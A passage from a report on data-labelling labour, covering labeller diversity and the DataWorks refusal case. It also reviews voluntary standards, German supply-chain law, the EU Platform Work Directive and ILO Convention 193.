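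A labelling company's social mission is closer to publicity when the company gives up nothing for it. Wages are payment for work, so even when they help labellers, they are no more a donation than an ordinary factory's wages. A company bears a cost for its mission when it hires people who need more training, pays more than it has to, or keeps workers on between orders. Figures on how poor recruits were when they joined don't measure these costs.

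An employer's motives and marketing may not matter to someone who needs the job, and a good reputation may bring in orders. But a client that believes it has already bought fair treatment has less reason to ask about contracts or unpaid hours, so the reputation can help poor conditions continue. Publishing labellers' pay, contract lengths and average time without work would let a client see whether the reputation is deserved.

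### Three reasons for a diverse workforce

People who call for more diverse labellers may want better labels, fairer access to jobs, or a say for the people a model will affect. The argument for better labels depends on labellers' backgrounds changing their answers in ways that improve the model. The argument for fairer access is that labelling jobs are valuable and scarce, so companies should not deny them to people for lacking a degree the work doesn't need. The argument for a say is that people should have some influence over systems that will judge them, such as a filter that decides whether their posts are abusive.

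Hiring decisions that serve one of these aims can easily fail to serve the others.

| Decision | Better labels | Fairer access | A say |
|---|---|---|---|
| School leavers draw boxes round pedestrians | Unlikely | Yes | No |
| Graduates from a targeted group label hate speech, and a majority vote decides | Possibly | Little | Little |
| Refugees label faces using the client's list of ethnicities | Unlikely | Yes | No |
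| Community representatives approve the categories, and an ordinary company does the labelling | Possibly | No | Yes |

A social enterprise that justifies its hiring by promising better labels makes poor people's jobs depend on their giving unusual answers. Maurer and colleagues found that income had no detectable effect on hate-speech ratings. On that evidence, better labels are no reason for a client to hire poor people for such work, though the argument from fair access is unaffected. Better labels are also no reason to hire school leavers for tasks with right answers, where they would have the most to gain.

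Fair access to a job matters only if the job is worth having. If a company recruits people from an excluded group to watch disturbing videos on one-month contracts, its workforce becomes more diverse, but that group bears more of the harm. Campaigners for fair access therefore have reason to care about working conditions too.

To have a say, labellers need some control over the instructions, the categories or the use of the model. They rarely have this, and the refugees who labelled faces in Sofia did not. Nobody chose labellers to speak for anyone, so a council or a user group might be more accountable, and it could advise on a model without its members labelling anything. But labellers often see problems before outsiders do, because they read the data.

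### What diversity asks of labellers

A client who hires one Black labeller or one disabled labeller for their "perspective" may treat that person's opinion as the group's. This is unreliable, as the labelling experiments showed, and unfair to the labeller, who may feel unable to give an unexpected answer. A client can avoid this by hiring several members of the group and asking each for their own judgement.

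Asking the targets of abuse to label it raises a harder problem. A project might have 100 labellers, ten of them from a group that the abuse targets, and need five answers for each of 10,000 comments. If the client wants half of the answers to come from that group, its ten members must each judge 2,500 comments, while everyone else judges about 278. They would read nine times as much abuse as their colleagues, and it would be aimed at their own group.

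Leaving out members of a targeted group would let other people decide what counts as an insult to them. Clients can limit group members' exposure by asking them to judge only a sample of comments, or only those that divided other labellers, though the second method would miss slurs that outsiders unanimously fail to recognise. Clients can also let people skip items and switch to other work without losing pay, since consent means little if refusing leaves them unpaid.

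A company has to ask labellers about themselves to show that its workforce is varied, or to find out whether 80 per cent of one group objected to a comment, but collecting this information can put labellers at risk. Uganda, where Sama had an office, punishes same-sex relationships with up to life imprisonment, so a form about sexual orientation could endanger labellers who answered truthfully. Removing names may not protect them. If only one person in a team of 40 belongs to a particular religion, colleagues could identify her answers in a published dataset.

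Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision systems to infer a person's ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. A platform could not, for instance, guess labellers' origins from their names and sort tasks accordingly. Asking people to state their ethnicity falls under general data protection law, which requires a strong justification, such as explicit consent, which an employee may not feel free to refuse.

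Clients may also need less of this information than they think. A client that only wants to predict individuals' answers could store those answers under a code and never ask about race, because Orlikowski and colleagues made equally good predictions from people's past answers alone. A client that wants to report how a group answered does need to ask, but it could have an independent organisation collect the information and share only totals.

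### The labellers who stopped a project

Labellers can also have a say by refusing work. The argument for a right to refuse is that people who help to make something share some responsibility for its foreseeable uses, and that nobody should have to choose between their job and taking part in what they believe is harm. *When Workers Want to Say No* (DiSalvo, Rothschild and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at DataWorks, the Georgia Tech programme, in unusual detail, using notes, emails and meetings from about nine months.

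The labellers first took a course, meeting a researcher for 90 minutes a week over three and a half months to learn how machine learning works and how data can mislead. They examined two COVID-19 maps that used the same colours for different numbers of cases. They also wrote a list of questions to ask about any new dataset and practised on an imaginary app for diagnosing insect bites, asking, for example, whether it would work on different skin tones.

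A few months later, a computing researcher at another institution asked DataWorks to label short statements as African American English or not. Some came from social media and forums, and a program had generated the rest. The researcher knew that the program was flawed and hoped to improve it. DataWorks was chosen over a crowd platform because the researcher wanted labellers who knew the dialect, and everyone working at DataWorks at the time was a Black American.

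The labellers objected almost at once. They knew that people in the South spoke differently from people in Chicago or Los Angeles. Many of the statements were sexual, and some were homophobic or anti-Asian. The labellers then began to doubt the project's purpose, asking "Who really wants to be able to identify Black speakers?" They asked to meet the client and stopped work until they had answers. DataWorks kept paying them by the hour.

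At the first meeting, the graduate student running the project explained that the labels would help to show how poor existing programs were, but this did not reassure the labellers. Several weeks later he came back with a filter for profanity, an option to mark a statement as "concerning" and a box for comments. The labellers then resumed work and finished the first batch.

The second batch arrived months later with profanity still in it, and new labellers had joined who saw only how the project might harm Black people. This time the lead investigator came herself. She agreed to delete the offensive statements under a stricter procedure and to put a Black student in charge of the work. One of the new labellers found the offer of a Black student insulting because it implied that their complaint was about the researcher's race. The investigator also suggested that the labellers translate sentences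 as well as label them, but they refused because they knew only a Southern dialect and "could not represent all Black people". She then proposed that they write an agreement on what the data could and could not be used for. They completed the project after she had signed it and the offensive statements were gone.

Whether the labellers were right about the danger is debatable. A program that recognises African American English could help someone to profile Black speakers, but toxicity classifiers have wrongly flagged harmless posts in the dialect, and a better model of it might reduce such mistakes. Deleting the offensive statements also made the sample less like what people actually write online. Even if the labellers were wrong, the stoppage was useful because it made the client explain the project and accept limits on it.

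Critics of a right to refuse could point out that labellers are neither elected nor expert, and that a client can send the work elsewhere. DiSalvo and colleagues concede that the agreement is nearly impossible to enforce and depends on goodwill. They also help run DataWorks, and the labellers did not co-write the paper, though they answered questions while it was being prepared.

The conditions at DataWorks were unusually favourable because it was small and subsidised, and its client was an academic with a reputation to protect. Outsourcing companies seldom have any of these advantages. According to Silva, people improving Google's Gemini models for GlobalLogic lost their jobs in 2025 after raising concerns about pay and conditions. An outsourcing company could still copy part of the arrangement by paying labellers for time spent on objections and letting them speak to the client directly.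 The contract with the client would then need to include the cost of a stoppage, because a small company cannot absorb it alone.

### What the rules cover

Five sets of rules turn some of these duties into standards or law. They deal mainly with pay, employment status and dismissal, and much less with what labellers work on.

| Rule | Force in December 2026 | Whom it can help | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
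| Partnership on AI guidelines | Voluntary | Labellers whose client adopts them | Everyone else |
| Living Tariff | Voluntary | Self-employed labellers whose client agrees to pay it | People with too few hours of work |
| German Supply Chain Act | Law, with enforcement reduced | Mainly staff of direct suppliers to large companies in Germany | Usually, people further down the chain |
| EU Platform Work Directive | On time in four of 27 countries | Platform labellers working in the EU | Labellers elsewhere, and ordinary office staff |
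| ILO Convention 193 | Binding on countries that ratify it | Platform labellers in those countries | Labellers in other countries |

### Voluntary standards

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, published guidelines in 2022 for clients that order labelling. It asks them to pay above the local living wage, run a small pilot first, choose suitable labellers, test the instructions and give labellers a regular way to communicate with them. A pilot helps clients set the right price because it shows how long a task takes. If a client expects a task to take three minutes and wants to pay $3 an hour, it will offer 15 cents. If the task takes five minutes, labellers will earn only $1.80 an hour, and the client should have offered 25 cents.

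Google's AI laboratory DeepMind worked with the Partnership to apply the guidelines to its own research. There is little evidence of what such commitments change for labellers. Google has adopted guidelines for buying labelling ethically, and Microsoft has assessed human rights risks in its AI supply chain, identifying low wages, unpaid work and unsafe conditions. Silva calls these potentially good steps but concludes that outsiders can hardly judge their effect while the companies disclose so little about their suppliers. Labellers have no authority to complain to if a client breaks the guidelines.

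The Living Tariff, WageIndicator's rate for self-employed labellers, comes closest to the wage that Snyder thinks employers owe. Suppose a labeller needs Ksh 30,000 a month to live on and spends Ksh 4,000 on internet, electricity and insurance. She works 180 hours, 20 of them unpaid:

$$\frac{30{,}000}{180} \approx 167 \qquad\qquad \frac{30{,}000 + 4{,}000}{160} \approx 213$$

Dividing what she needs by all her hours would give Ksh 167 an hour. A rate that also covers her costs and unpaid time is more than a quarter higher. Even that rate is enough only if she can find 160 paid hours, which most of the Egyptian labellers could not.

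WageIndicator and the Data Labelers Association discussed the method in a webinar in May 2026. The announcement, WageIndicator's *AI Runs on Human Labour* (2026), describes the method as unfinished for outsourced AI work and says its limits and who should take responsibility are still open questions. There are no figures yet on whether any client has raised its pay to meet the tariff.

### Germany's Supply Chain Act

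Germany went further with its Supply Chain Due Diligence Act, which requires companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany to analyse human rights risks, act to prevent or remedy them, and run a complaints procedure. The analysis normally covers only direct suppliers, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). A German carmaker that orders labelled street scenes from an Indian company would therefore have to examine that company. If the carmaker instead buys a finished pedestrian detector from a software firm, its analysis usually wouldn't cover the people who labelled the data.

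The government has since moved to weaken the law. In September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill that retroactively removes the duty to report to the regulator and abolishes nine of the thirteen offences, as the auditors' chamber WPK's *Immediate Relief for Companies under the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act* explains. Before parliament had debated the bill, the economics ministry told the regulator to pursue only serious violations. Hardly anyone else can step in if the regulator does nothing, because the act does not provide for private enforcement, as the law firm Jones Day's *German Regulator Adjusts Enforcement Practice Regarding the German Supply Chain Act* points out. The broadcaster ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* later reported that the ministry was systematically weakening the regulator's checks.

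In July 2026 the governing parties agreed that only a few large companies should still have to watch for human rights abuses in their supply chains. *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026) gives 150 as the headline figure. Without public reports, outsiders will also find it harder to learn whether the companies still covered have ever looked at their labelling suppliers.

A European law will eventually replace the German one. It requires companies to look deeper into their supply chains, which would suit labelling. But a political agreement of December 2025 limited it to companies that employ 5,000 people or more and have yearly sales of at least €1.5 billion. Countries have until 2028 to put it into national law, and it takes effect in 2029. Silva regards the law as a possible route to more accountability because large technology companies are well above the threshold. Smaller firms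 that order labels, including many AI start-ups, are below it.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, unlike supply-chain law, gives rights to workers themselves. It applies to platforms that organise work done in the EU, including online work, wherever the platform has its headquarters. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that person to be an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

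Some labellers in Europe will still be self-employed under this test, especially those who choose their own tasks and hours, but the directive also protects them against automated management. A human must make any decision to close an account, and the platform must give written reasons for closing it or for refusing to pay for work. The directive does not cover the Indian labeller whom Outlier suspended without a proper explanation, because he works in India. If he had worked in France, he would have had a right to one once France had passed the law needed to implement the directive.

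People hired through an intermediary must receive the same protection as those who deal directly with the platform, if necessary by making the companies jointly liable. This could help people in long chains, such as the French labeller whose work passed through companies in five countries. It may be difficult in practice, as food delivery shows. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) describe subcontracting as a structural problem in German delivery work and support a ban on it, as proposed by the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states.

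Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had implemented the directive by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, cited by Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

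Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights, urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Governments that don't may be fined. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a whistle-blower directive.

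It is far too early for evidence of how the directive affects labellers, and some of its effects may be harmful. Most labelling can move across borders more easily than food delivery can, so a platform that finds European labellers too expensive or too risky could recruit elsewhere, except for tasks that need a European language or local knowledge.

### The ILO's convention on platform work

A new convention from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, could extend similar rights well beyond Europe. The ILO's annual conference adopted Convention 193, on decent work in the platform economy, on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It covers both online and in-person work, and Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) gives data labelling and content moderation as examples. The World Bank's estimate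 of the number of platform workers worldwide in 2023 ranges from 154 million to 435 million, according to WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide*, and labellers are a small part of those workers.

The preliminary legal analysis *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (193)* explains that the convention generally covers self-employed people, though some protections vary with employment status. Freedom of association, collective bargaining and a safe working environment apply to everyone. All platform workers can also ask for a written explanation and review of an important automated decision, such as a refusal to pay or a suspension. A platform that made its workers give up collective legal action would be harder to defend in a country that had ratified the convention.

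The convention helps labellers least on pay. It requires governments to guarantee employees the minimum wage, but only to consider whether it should also apply to other workers. Most labellers on crowd platforms are self-employed, so they depend on their governments to extend the minimum wage to them or reclassify them as employees. Asian Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* describes the convention's broad scope as a win for workers but adds that labour groups had to give up some of their demands. The conference also ran out of time to finish a separate recommendation that would have given governments more detailed guidance.

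ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, and normally take effect a year after two countries have ratified. The United States voted against this one and Britain abstained, so it is unlikely to help American labellers on Outlier or Mechanical Turk soon. Ratification by Egypt, India, Kenya or the Philippines would matter more for most of the labellers in the surveys and interviews.

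Even then, an employee in an outsourcing company's office would probably gain little, because such a company is not usually a platform. Office labellers in Nairobi or Imus have to rely on ordinary labour law and their own contracts. The Kenyan courts' decision on whether Meta was the moderators' employer therefore matters to them, because it could make a client responsible for conditions in a supplier's office.
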